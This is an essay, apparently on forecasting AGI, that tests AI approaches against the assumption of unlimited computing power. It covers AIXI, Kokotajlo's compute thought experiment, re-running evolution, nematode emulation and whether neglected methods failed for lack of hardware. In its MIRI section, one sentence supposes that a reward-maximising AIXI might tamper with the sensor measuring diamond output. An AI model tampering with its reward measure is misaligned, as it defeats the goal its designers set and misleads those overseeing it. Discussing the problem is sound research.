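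No machine ever ran the perfect program. People instead built an approximation that Shannon described in the same paper, which looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position with a rough formula. The formula counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about $10^9$ variations, or 17 minutes at the speed Shannon assumed. Because Shannon had defined the perfect program, he knew that the score should approximate the exact result of a complete search, which is a win, draw or loss.

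Poe's second argument, in the Southern Literary Messenger, was that the automaton could not be a genuine machine because it sometimes lost. He reasoned that any principle that let a machine win one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to design than one that always wins. He was plainly right about real machines. With unlimited computing power, though, Poe is nearly right, because the search that finds a good move in one position finds the best move in all of them, although even perfect play might only draw. Poe applied something roughly true of a machine without limits to one that somebody had to build, and forecasters still make this mistake.

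### AIXI

Chess is an easy case because the programmer knows the rules. Shannon wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the chess machine's chief weakness was its inability to learn from its mistakes. A general program would have to work out the rules of its world from experience. The best-known design that does this in theory is AIXI, which the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000.

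AIXI acts in steps. At step $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a number that measures success. It continues until a final step $m$, and it chooses each action by the formula

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be generating AIXI's world, $U$ for a general-purpose computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced exactly its observations so far and gives each one a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is a mathematical version of the preference for simple explanations. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit program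 about a millionth.

The rest resembles Shannon's search, with an uncertain world in place of an opponent. AIXI looks ahead to step $m$, choosing the best action at each of its turns (the "max" in the formula) and averaging over everything that might happen next (the sum). It then takes the action with the largest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, however fast it is. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some run forever without producing the next observation. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify every program that never finishes. AIXI requires a machine that can complete infinitely many steps, unlike Shannon's chess program, which would eventually finish.

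Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. It first searches all proofs up to some length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. This search is enormous but is done only once. At each decision, AIXItl runs the programs that passed and follows the one that estimates the highest reward. Each decision takes about $t \times 2^l$ steps.

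That cost is absurd even for tiny programs. Suppose that $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and that each program takes a single operation. A cluster that performs $10^{19}$ operations a second would need

$$\frac{2^{100}}{10^{19}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 4{,}000 \text{ years}$$

for each decision. At 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence, there are roughly $10^{301}$ programs to try.

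AIXI is still the strongest evidence that theory passes the unlimited-computing test, despite its limitations. Its reward comes from outside, so somebody else has to decide what to reward. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can generate. No program can generate AIXI, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself and would have no particular reason to protect its own hardware. Its behavior also depends on the choice of $U$. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice can give AIXI a prior under which any departure from some pointless routine would almost certainly be disastrous, so it never tries one. A forecaster can learn quite a lot from AIXI about what a general learner would have to do, but almost nothing about when somebody will build one.

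### A trillion times more computing power

The test is more useful when the computing power is large but finite. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" means order of magnitude), pointed out that unlimited compute trivially suffices, because a big enough search would eventually find a neural network that works. He asked instead what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and $10^{12}$ times as much compute. Well-known training runs of the time had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so his imaginary budget was $10^{35}$ FLOP. His question was about transformative AI, which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That standard differs from AGI, though most of his examples aim at general ability.

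He proposed five designs:

- OmegaStar enlarges AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, about ten-million-fold, to the size of a human brain. Learning one game would take at most $10^{30}$ FLOP, so learning 30,000 games would take about $3 \times 10^{34}$. The rest of the budget goes on predicting text, images and video from the internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) starts from a language model with $10^{17}$ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Its makers arrange calls to the model into a bureaucracy that splits a task into parts, does them and combines the results. They then breed 50,000 such bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
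- Crystal Nights re-runs evolution in a virtual world. Kokotajlo cites Ajeya Cotra's estimate that this would take about $10^{41}$ FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature was.
- Skunkworks designs rockets and other machines by simulating them. It makes each simulation a million times more detailed and tries 1,000 variants in each of 1,000 generations, which uses up the factor of $10^{12}$ exactly.
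- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain and fills in whatever the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible detail. One simulated year costs about $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI within five years in this scenario at 90 per cent, or 99 per cent if he ignored other people's doubts. Cotra's best guess implied about 50 per cent. Kokotajlo thought that someone who moved from her figure to 80 per cent should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. Replying to *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he stressed that he did not expect anyone to have so much compute soon. The thought experiment measures how far short the ideas of 2020 fall, and separate projections estimate how quickly cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods will close the gap.

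Ninety per cent sounds modest if the designs are five separate chances. Five independent projects that each had a 37 per cent chance of success would together give

$$1 - 0.63^5 \approx 0.90$$

But the designs could fail for shared reasons. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both need networks to keep improving as they grow, while Crystal Nights and Neuromorph need trial and error to find a mind within the number of tries that the available computing power allows. Skunkworks might succeed and produce only better rocket engines, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure it would matter much. If the other four all failed for the same reason, the chance that at least one design works would be close to the chance for a single design.

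Some of the designs also have more evidence behind them than others. By 2020, researchers had measured how the performance of language models improved with size, so the first two designs extrapolate a trend, though very far beyond the data. Nobody had measured anything similar for breeding bureaucracies or simulated brains. The figure of fifty thousand generations means little unless we know how much each generation improves the result. The only large-scale evidence that blind selection can produce general intelligence is that evolution on Earth did so once.

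### Running evolution again

Evolution seems to be a method that would work with unlimited computing power, since it has already produced intelligence. A programmer with that much power could simulate a billion years of variation and selection without understanding intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computing power this would take and asked whether it would work.

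They counted neurons, on the view that the expensive part is simulating brains to see which do best. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, makes $10^{24}$, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the work by $10^9$:

$$10^{25} \text{ neurons} \times 10^9 = 10^{34} \text{ neurons' worth of simulation at once}$$

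Simulating a neuron might take from about 1 FLOP/s, in models that lump many neurons together, to about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s in very detailed ones. Shulman and Bostrom gave a total range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The inputs they list seem to give $10^{34}$ at the low end, so their lower figure may be a mistake or may include a reduction they don't mention. A year at $10^{34}$ FLOP/s is $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, which is close to the estimate Kokotajlo took from Cotra and about three million times his budget.

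The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, gaining the 18 orders of magnitude to $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years, and gaining the 28 to $10^{44}$ would take nearly 190.

An engineer could search for intelligence much more efficiently than nature did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the energy chemistry of a cell. Much of natural selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and it often worked against large brains because they use so much energy. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained animals, removing the energy penalty for big brains, and filling the virtual world with monoliths that dispense food for solving puzzles. Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings might come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no basis for choosing among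 them. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce their most demanding case to $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, within reach of a big modern cluster, but with savings of 5, even the least demanding case stays far out of reach. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be small for a world of abstract puzzles and enormous for a physically realistic one.

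All of this assumes that evolution would produce intelligence a second time. Any species that can ask how likely that is will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely it was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If intelligence arises on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, a programmer who re-ran the history of a planet where it did arise would almost certainly get no intelligence, and might have to simulate $10^{1000}$ planets to get it once.

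How much it matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so you should be about 99 per cent confident of heads. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more people. This exactly cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

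The Self-Indication Assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve, because there would then be many more observers like us. It does so by a factor of up to $10^{1000}$, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a factual question in this way, and it does seem far too quick. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the evidence has to come from other parts of the evolutionary record.

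Some of that evidence is encouraging. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use separately, as did crows and elephants. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee intelligence in other lineages, so these steps were probably not flukes. This argument has two gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, and an octopus brain may work in a way that could never be scaled up to human level.

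The timing of evolution provides another clue. If intelligence needed $n$ very unlikely steps in order, the chance of completing them within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and that humans appeared with 1.1 billion left. Among planets where all $n$ steps happen in time, the share that finish at least as early as Earth did is

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n$$

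The probability is about 21 per cent for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred, so a long chain of lucky steps is very improbable. Under the same model, there was probably at most one such step in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. Their evidence makes it less likely that some nearly impossible step lies between a simple nervous system and a clever animal. They treat the claim that a human engineer can find the same steps with fewer resources as a separate premise that needs its own support.

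### A worm that no computer can imitate

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the reverse case, where computing power is plentiful but no adequate program exists. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, takes about $3.6 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s. A gaming graphics card is nearly 300,000 times faster. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) confirms that consumer hardware has more than enough computing power and memory for the simulation.

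*Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2011 survey on the forum LessWrong, found only unfinished projects with gaps filled by guesswork and concluded that emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away. That same year, Dalrymple, a researcher working on a worm project called Nemaload, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem is still open and that he abandoned Nemaload in 2012.

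The best recent models reproduce parts of the worm's behaviour. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, connects them to a simulated body and produces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The team checked single-neuron models against direct electrical recordings for only five neurons and inferred the rest from similar cells. Also in 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predict the worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

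*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main barrier to brain emulation "is not hardware or algorithms" but experimental data. The 1986 diagram of the worm's wiring combined parts of five different animals, and as many as half of the connections can differ from worm to worm. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the neurons at once. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, chemicals that carry signals outside the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the diagram didn't predict.

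Unlimited computing power would not fill this gap. An infinitely fast machine could try every possible set of values for the missing quantities and keep those that fit the recordings, but many different sets would fit equally well. Choosing among them takes experiments on living worms. A forecast of brain emulation based only on the growth of computing power is therefore likely to be much too early.

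The worm is weaker evidence about AGI in general, because a program can be intelligent without copying any animal. The record of modelling the worm also isn't typical of all brain modelling. Models of the fruit fly's whole brain, based on newer wiring diagrams, have correctly predicted some neural responses in feeding and grooming. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, far sooner than the 2011 survey did, but both estimates are informal judgements.

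### How much the test can tell a forecaster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group in Berkeley, California, has been the main defender of studying problems as if computing power were unlimited. Its researchers argue that people who can't say how they would solve a problem by brute force are confused about the problem itself, and that faster machines won't fix this. In 2015 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, gave the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, yet nobody knows how to write the program. AIXI doesn't help, because it maximises a reward signal, and the easiest way to do that might be to tamper with whatever measures the diamond.

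Shannon's chess paper supports MIRI's view, since he could see from the exact program what a practical one had to approximate. But passing the test is little evidence that a method will work on real machines. Exhaustive search and AIXItl both pass, and neither will ever run at a useful size. Computers took another 47 years after Shannon's paper to beat the world chess champion, and he could not have predicted that delay from his calculation.

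Failing the test may not matter much either. MIRI's inference is logically sound, because anyone who can solve a problem with a finite computer could solve it with an infinite one, but people may already have a method without knowing it. If asked in 2010 to write a conversational program for an infinitely fast machine, most researchers would probably have said they couldn't. Yet they already knew how to train a neural network to predict the next word, and scaled-up versions of that method later produced programs that converse. They had no theory predicting that it would work. In the forum post *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, the writer reports an intuition that a simple network could not learn certain complex techniques, but he thinks he would have said the same in 2016 about things that networks have since done.

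MIRI's researchers argue that building a powerful system without understanding why it works is dangerous. This is a serious reason to do the theory first, but it doesn't mean everyone will, so a forecast of when AGI arrives has to allow for people who build it without understanding it.

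## Judging the claim that an old theory failed for lack of hardware

A method good enough for AGI may already exist without anyone recognising it, as next-word prediction once did, and supporters of neglected approaches often argue that theirs is the one. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The method failed in a certain year.
2. The computers of that year were N times too slow for it.
3. Computers have since become at least N times faster.
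4. The method should therefore work now.

Most of the trouble comes from the second step, which assumes that nothing else was wrong with the method and that somebody knows N. Even people who were right about the hardware have been vague about N. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive neural networks, said in the 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that the computers of the 1980s had been thousands of times too slow for them, but he wrote that they had been millions of times too slow in his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*.

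Whether a theory needs a thousand or a million times more computing per dollar changes the forecast by 15 years. Jürgen Schmidhuber estimates in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 15 years and a millionfold gain takes 30. A forecaster starting from 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues published a famous paper on training neural networks, would have expected success in 2001 if a thousandfold gain were enough, or in 2016 if it took a millionfold gain. The decisive success came in 2012, when computing was about 160,000 ($10^{26/5}$) times cheaper than in 1986.

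Hinton at least chose his figures after the method had worked. Supporters of a method that still doesn't work can raise N every time faster machines disappoint them, and then no result will ever count against it. Four checks help to separate a good case from an excuse:

- Did results improve with computing power at the time? A method that lacks only speed should do somewhat better on a machine ten times faster, or on a smaller version of the problem.
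- Did a comparable field with bigger machines do better?
- Did people change the method when they revived it? If so, the changes deserve part of the credit.
- Did rival methods get the same hardware? A method that wins only because its rivals ran on slower machines hasn't shown that it is better.

### Moravec's thirty frozen years

Moravec made this argument for AI as a whole. By his account the field "marked time" from 1960 to 1990. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold over those years, but individual AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones:

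| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | among the costliest of its day | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | not given | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
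| 1994 | not given | not given | 30 |

Moravec blames a lack of funding for most of this. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, who stopped paying for the largest computers. Military funding fell again as the Vietnam War ended, and when budgets recovered in the 1980s, more research groups had to share them. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

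In this history, AI laboratories of the 1950s had the largest computers available and lost them because their programs did badly. The small machines were therefore partly a result of AI's failure as well as a possible cause of it. This makes the flat line at 1 MIPS weaker evidence than it seems that a lack of hardware held AI back. The history doesn't refute Moravec, since by his reckoning even the largest computer of 1958 was far too slow.

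Chess is his comparison case. Computer companies liked the publicity, so from 1960 they lent chess programmers their best machines. Program ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700, world-champion level, in 1997, while the number of move sequences the programs could examine grew ten-million-fold. Chess programmers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers and had much the same training, so better hardware is a plausible reason for their better results.

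But chess also suits computers unusually well. The rules are short and fixed, and a program that searches further will generally play better. Nobody in 1970 knew how to turn extra searching into a better translation from Russian. Chess programs also improved in ways that had nothing to do with speed. With 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking one half-move further takes 30 times the work, so ten million times more searching buys fewer than five extra half-moves. A trick called alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best it cuts the cost of each half-move from a factor of 30 to about 5.5, and then the same increase buys nine. Reaching nine without the trick would take

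$$30^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$$

times more searching instead of ten million. Moravec acknowledges that chess needed "a handful of good ideas" as well as speed. He names satellite-image analysis and oil exploration as other fields that kept large machines and did well, but he also says their results were closely held secrets, so few people could check.

AI programs did start to improve from 1990, when the freeze in computing power ended and the power available to each program began doubling about once a year. Software that read text and recognised speech came into use. But in many cases the methods had changed too, so the improvement did not come just from running old programs on faster computers. Character-reading programs at 10 MIPS relied on hand-built feature detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned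 everything that way.

One of Moravec's examples comes closer to a pure shortage of speed. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebraic conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would take 250 weeks, or nearly five years. A laboratory could have done it in the 1970s if the program had fitted in memory, but no laboratory was going to give up its only shared computer for five years to a search that might find nothing.

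Moravec makes a good case that 1 MIPS was too little computing power to do AI research properly. His case that the ideas of 1960 were sound is much weaker, because most of the later successes he cites used different ideas.

### Neural networks up to 2012

Supporters of old methods cite neural networks more often than any other precedent. Neural network research had some failures for lack of hardware and at least one that no hardware could have fixed.

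That one belongs to the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Early versions were physical machines. According to LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, the original stored its weights in motor-driven dials. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what such a device cannot do. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the device should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$. The device must stay silent when both inputs are off, so $t \geq 0$. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. Adding these gives

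$$w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$$

and so it also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. A perceptron a billion times faster would make the same mistake.

A second layer of units between input and output solves the problem, but somebody has to find the weights for that layer. University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* records that many researchers tried and failed to train such networks, and that the field lost faith in them. Schmidhuber disputes the apparent conclusion that the theory was missing. He points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were already training networks with many layers in Ukraine in 1965, and that in 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the algorithm now called backpropagation. If he is right, the theory was ready, but the people giving up on neural networks didn't know it, so it didn't affect what they built.

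Backpropagation runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires units whose output changes smoothly. The units of the 1950s and 1960s were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, and the calculation could not show which way to adjust the weight. Yann LeCun, who built some of the first practical image-recognition networks at Bell Laboratories, says that researchers used on–off units largely because multiplication was so slow. Smooth units became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second. On this account, slow machines helped to keep people from finding the idea, so it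 is hard to say whether the field lacked the hardware or the idea.

MIT Technology Review calls the paper that Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published on backpropagation in 1986 Hinton's breakthrough. By the 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on the method anyway. Hinton's 2015 slides list four reasons why it had disappointed them:

1. The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
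2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
4. They used the wrong activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output.

Only one of these is a shortage of hardware. The last is worth working through, because it shows how hardware and method can substitute for each other. The usual activation function was an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. As backpropagation works back through the layers, it multiplies the error signal by that slope each time. With weights of about 1, the signal that reaches the first of ten layers has shrunk to at most

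$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

and the first layer learns about a million times more slowly than the last. A computer a million times faster could roughly make up for this by training for longer. With twenty layers it would have to be $10^{12}$ times faster. The replacement, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the signal passes through undiminished. One changed line of code did the work of an enormous increase in computing power. Even this idea was old, since Schmidhuber dates it to 1969.

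In the 1990s there was decent evidence that neural networks worked where people had enough labelled examples. LeCun's team had trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s their system was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States. But training even a simple network of this kind could take weeks on a workstation that managed 10 million FLOP/s, and a researcher who waited three weeks for each result could try only about 17 designs a year. Three weeks at that speed is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, which a graphics card rated at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s could in principle do in a fifth of a second.

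Faster hardware also existed at the time, but it did not help much. In the early 1990s LeCun and his colleagues built a chip called ANNA that ran their trained networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations, a lead of over 13 years at Schmidhuber's rate of hardware improvement. It was about as accurate as the workstations and came close to commercial use, but the company dropped it for software on ordinary signal-processing chips. Its failure is weak evidence about whether more training compute would have helped, because ANNA did not speed up training, where the shortage was.

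The decisive result came in 2012 from Alex Krizhevsky, who worked in Hinton's laboratory. ImageNet was a contest in which programs had to label photographs from 1,000 categories, after learning from 1.2 million examples. Krizhevsky's network, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 16.4 per cent of the pictures. The best rival scored 26.1 per cent. He trained it on GPUs, but he also used rectified linear units and a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units for each training example so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Faster machines, more data and better methods all arrived together, and the contest result can't tell us how much each was worth. (Andrej Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network does better, because it changes them separately.)

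Two other facts favour the hardware explanation. First, Hinton conceded in his 2015 slides that training can work without "pre-training", the method that began the revival around 2006 and that many people thought was the missing idea. In pre-training, a network first learns the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time. This helps mainly when labelled data is scarce, so the apparent breakthrough in theory was partly a way of coping with a shortage of data. Second, Krizhevsky was not the only researcher to succeed with GPUs. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, describes a GPU-trained network from his own group that more than halved the error rate in an image-recognition contest in 2011. When separate teams succeed with similar methods within a year or two of cheap GPUs arriving, the GPUs probably contributed a lot.

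The rival methods are harder to judge. In the 1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines, a simpler method of sorting data into classes, because they gave repeatable results on the computers available and had a better theory. The losing entries at ImageNet were complicated, largely hand-engineered systems, and the contest does not show how they would have done with the same GPUs as the winner. Their early stages had only a few adjustable settings, so extra computing power would probably have helped them less. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives a reason to distrust later comparisons. Once a method becomes fashionable, more people tune it and find better configurations, so its lead grows partly because of the extra tuning.

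### What was ready in 1991

Schmidhuber makes the strongest version of the hardware claim. He says his group in Munich published many of the basic ideas of modern deep learning between 1990 and 1991. His list includes pre-training, transferring what one network has learned to another, networks trained to compete with each other, and a close relative of the transformer, the design behind current language models. He thinks people couldn't sell products based on these ideas until computers became faster.

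One of Schmidhuber's examples supports the claim quite well. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can remember information over long sequences, was learning simple artificial languages in the early 2000s. Schmidhuber says computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google and Facebook could base their translation services on it in 2016 and 2017. If the cost falls tenfold every five years, that takes 15 years, which is about how long it took.

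The LSTM used in 2016 did not yet exist in 1991. That year, Jürgen Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter showed why error signals shrink or explode as they pass back through many layers, which diagnosed the problem but only began to solve it. The group described LSTM in 1995 and published its main paper in 1997. They added the forget gate, an important component, around 2000, and in 2006 a training method that made LSTM practical for speech. So researchers were still developing the method for about 15 of the 25 years in which it was supposedly held back by hardware.

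Schmidhuber also gives good evidence that hardware was not always the obstacle. Most networks of the early 1990s could handle fewer than ten successive steps of computation. By 1993, without new hardware, his pre-training method had solved tasks that needed more than 1,000. He estimates that the computers it used were about a million times slower per dollar than those of 2019.

Schmidhuber's dates have drawn objections, and he admits that writing the history of a field he helped to create looks like a conflict of interest. For forecasting, who deserves the credit matters less than whether anyone could have picked these ideas out at the time. In 1991 they were a few technical reports among thousands. A forecaster who knew that the key ideas already existed would still not have known which ones they were or how much work remained on them. For example, Schmidhuber says the transformer's 1991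 relative is formally equivalent to one variant of the transformer, but companies adopted a different version, which brought gains of its own.

### Approaches that got what they asked for

Other approaches to AI have also received far better machines, or whatever else their supporters said they lacked, and have not produced general intelligence.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most expensive. In 1982 the Japanese government set out to build computers for logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The engineers built the computers they had promised. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with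 512 processors, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world.

The project did not produce intelligent programs. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported specialists as saying that it had moved away from advancing AI and towards parallel processing and logic programming for their own sake. When it ended in 1992, its supporters could still argue that 512 processors were too few. Computing has since become several million times cheaper at Schmidhuber's rate, but logic programming has remained a specialised tool. Anyone who still thinks the project failed for lack of hardware now needs to propose an N larger than several million and justify that choice.

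Genetic programming is a more interesting failure because its results improved with computing power. John Koza, an American computer scientist, developed the method from the late 1980s. A computer generates a population of random programs, tests each one, and breeds the best by swapping parts between them. Over about fifteen years, Koza moved from a single workstation to a cluster of 1,000 processors and ran the programs for longer, so the total computation he used grew roughly a hundred-thousandfold. His results went from textbook exercises to electronic circuits that matched patented inventions. In 2005, he and his colleagues received a patent for a controller designed by genetic programming.

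More computing power made Koza's method better at designing circuits but no more general, most likely because every problem he solved came with an automatic test of success and each run started again from random programs. A supporter in 2005 who extrapolated from his results could therefore have wrongly expected general intelligence after another few orders of magnitude of computing power. Evolutionary search has since revived in systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, but there a language model proposes the changes to each program. This is a large change to the method, and much of the system's success is due to the language model.

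The argument for Cyc had the same form as the one about hardware, with knowledge in place of speed. Douglas Lenat started the project in Texas in 1984, on the theory that programs failed because they had no common sense. His staff wrote everyday facts, such as that a person can't be in two places at once, into a formal language by hand. He expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of facts and rules and his company, Cycorp, was selling it to businesses, but people were still writing rules for it. The argument had the same weakness as the one about hardware, because nobody could say how many facts would be enough.

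OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched as an open-source project in 2008, combines several of these methods. Logical reasoning, evolutionary program search and neural networks all work on one shared store of knowledge, and Goertzel expects each to help where the others get stuck. In a 2006 talk, he argued that a technological singularity was possible within ten years if people really tried. The ten years passed without one, though he could fairly reply that nobody had funded the attempt on the scale he wanted. In 2023 he and his colleagues described Hyperon, a nearly complete rewrite that keeps the old principles and is meant to run on many more machines. An early version for developers followed in 2024.

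Hyperon's supporters haven't shown that it improves much with scale, even at small sizes, whereas a neural network could already read cheques in 1995. They can say that their theory has never been properly tested on modern hardware, but a forecaster has little reason to believe that hardware is what holds Hyperon back until it does some measurable task better with more computing power.

### The hardware lottery

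Supporters of a neglected method can also reply that machines got faster at the wrong kinds of computation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this problem its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. GPUs are the standard example. Engineers designed them to draw video games, which takes huge numbers of identical multiplications in parallel, and neural networks happen to need the same thing. Hooker describes the decades when neural networks lacked suitable machines as lost.

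A method gains much less from newer hardware if it needs computation that current chips handle badly. Capsule networks, which Hinton proposed to help programs recognise objects from different angles, are one example. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a program writes a passage by refining all of it at once over several rounds. Chip makers have optimised their products for transformers, so a better method could lose out just because it runs slowly on those chips. Logic programming follows long, branching chains of rules, which GPUs process poorly, so it could not use most of the millionfold hardware gain since 1992.

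This is a fair point, but the Fifth Generation project shows that lack of hardware can't explain every failure. Hooker notes that in the 1980s both the Japanese project and the Connection Machine, an American parallel computer, suited the programming languages of logic-based AI, while nobody was building comparable machines for large neural networks. Logic-based AI still lost out to neural networks, despite having suitable hardware and funding. LeCun's experience supports the same conclusion. His group spent a decade designing chips for neural networks, but the method finally took off on chips designed for other purposes.

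Software matters as well. LeCun thinks computer-vision researchers largely ignored record-breaking results from neural networks before 2012, and that nearly all of them switched to neural networks within two years after Krizhevsky's team released its code. Jeffrey Dean of Google credits the next decade's progress to both open-source software and specialised chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence what chip manufacturers build by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which creates a market for it. The paper also concedes that new tools tend to follow whichever approach already dominates. For example, a company will design a chip for transformers because it already has customers for one.

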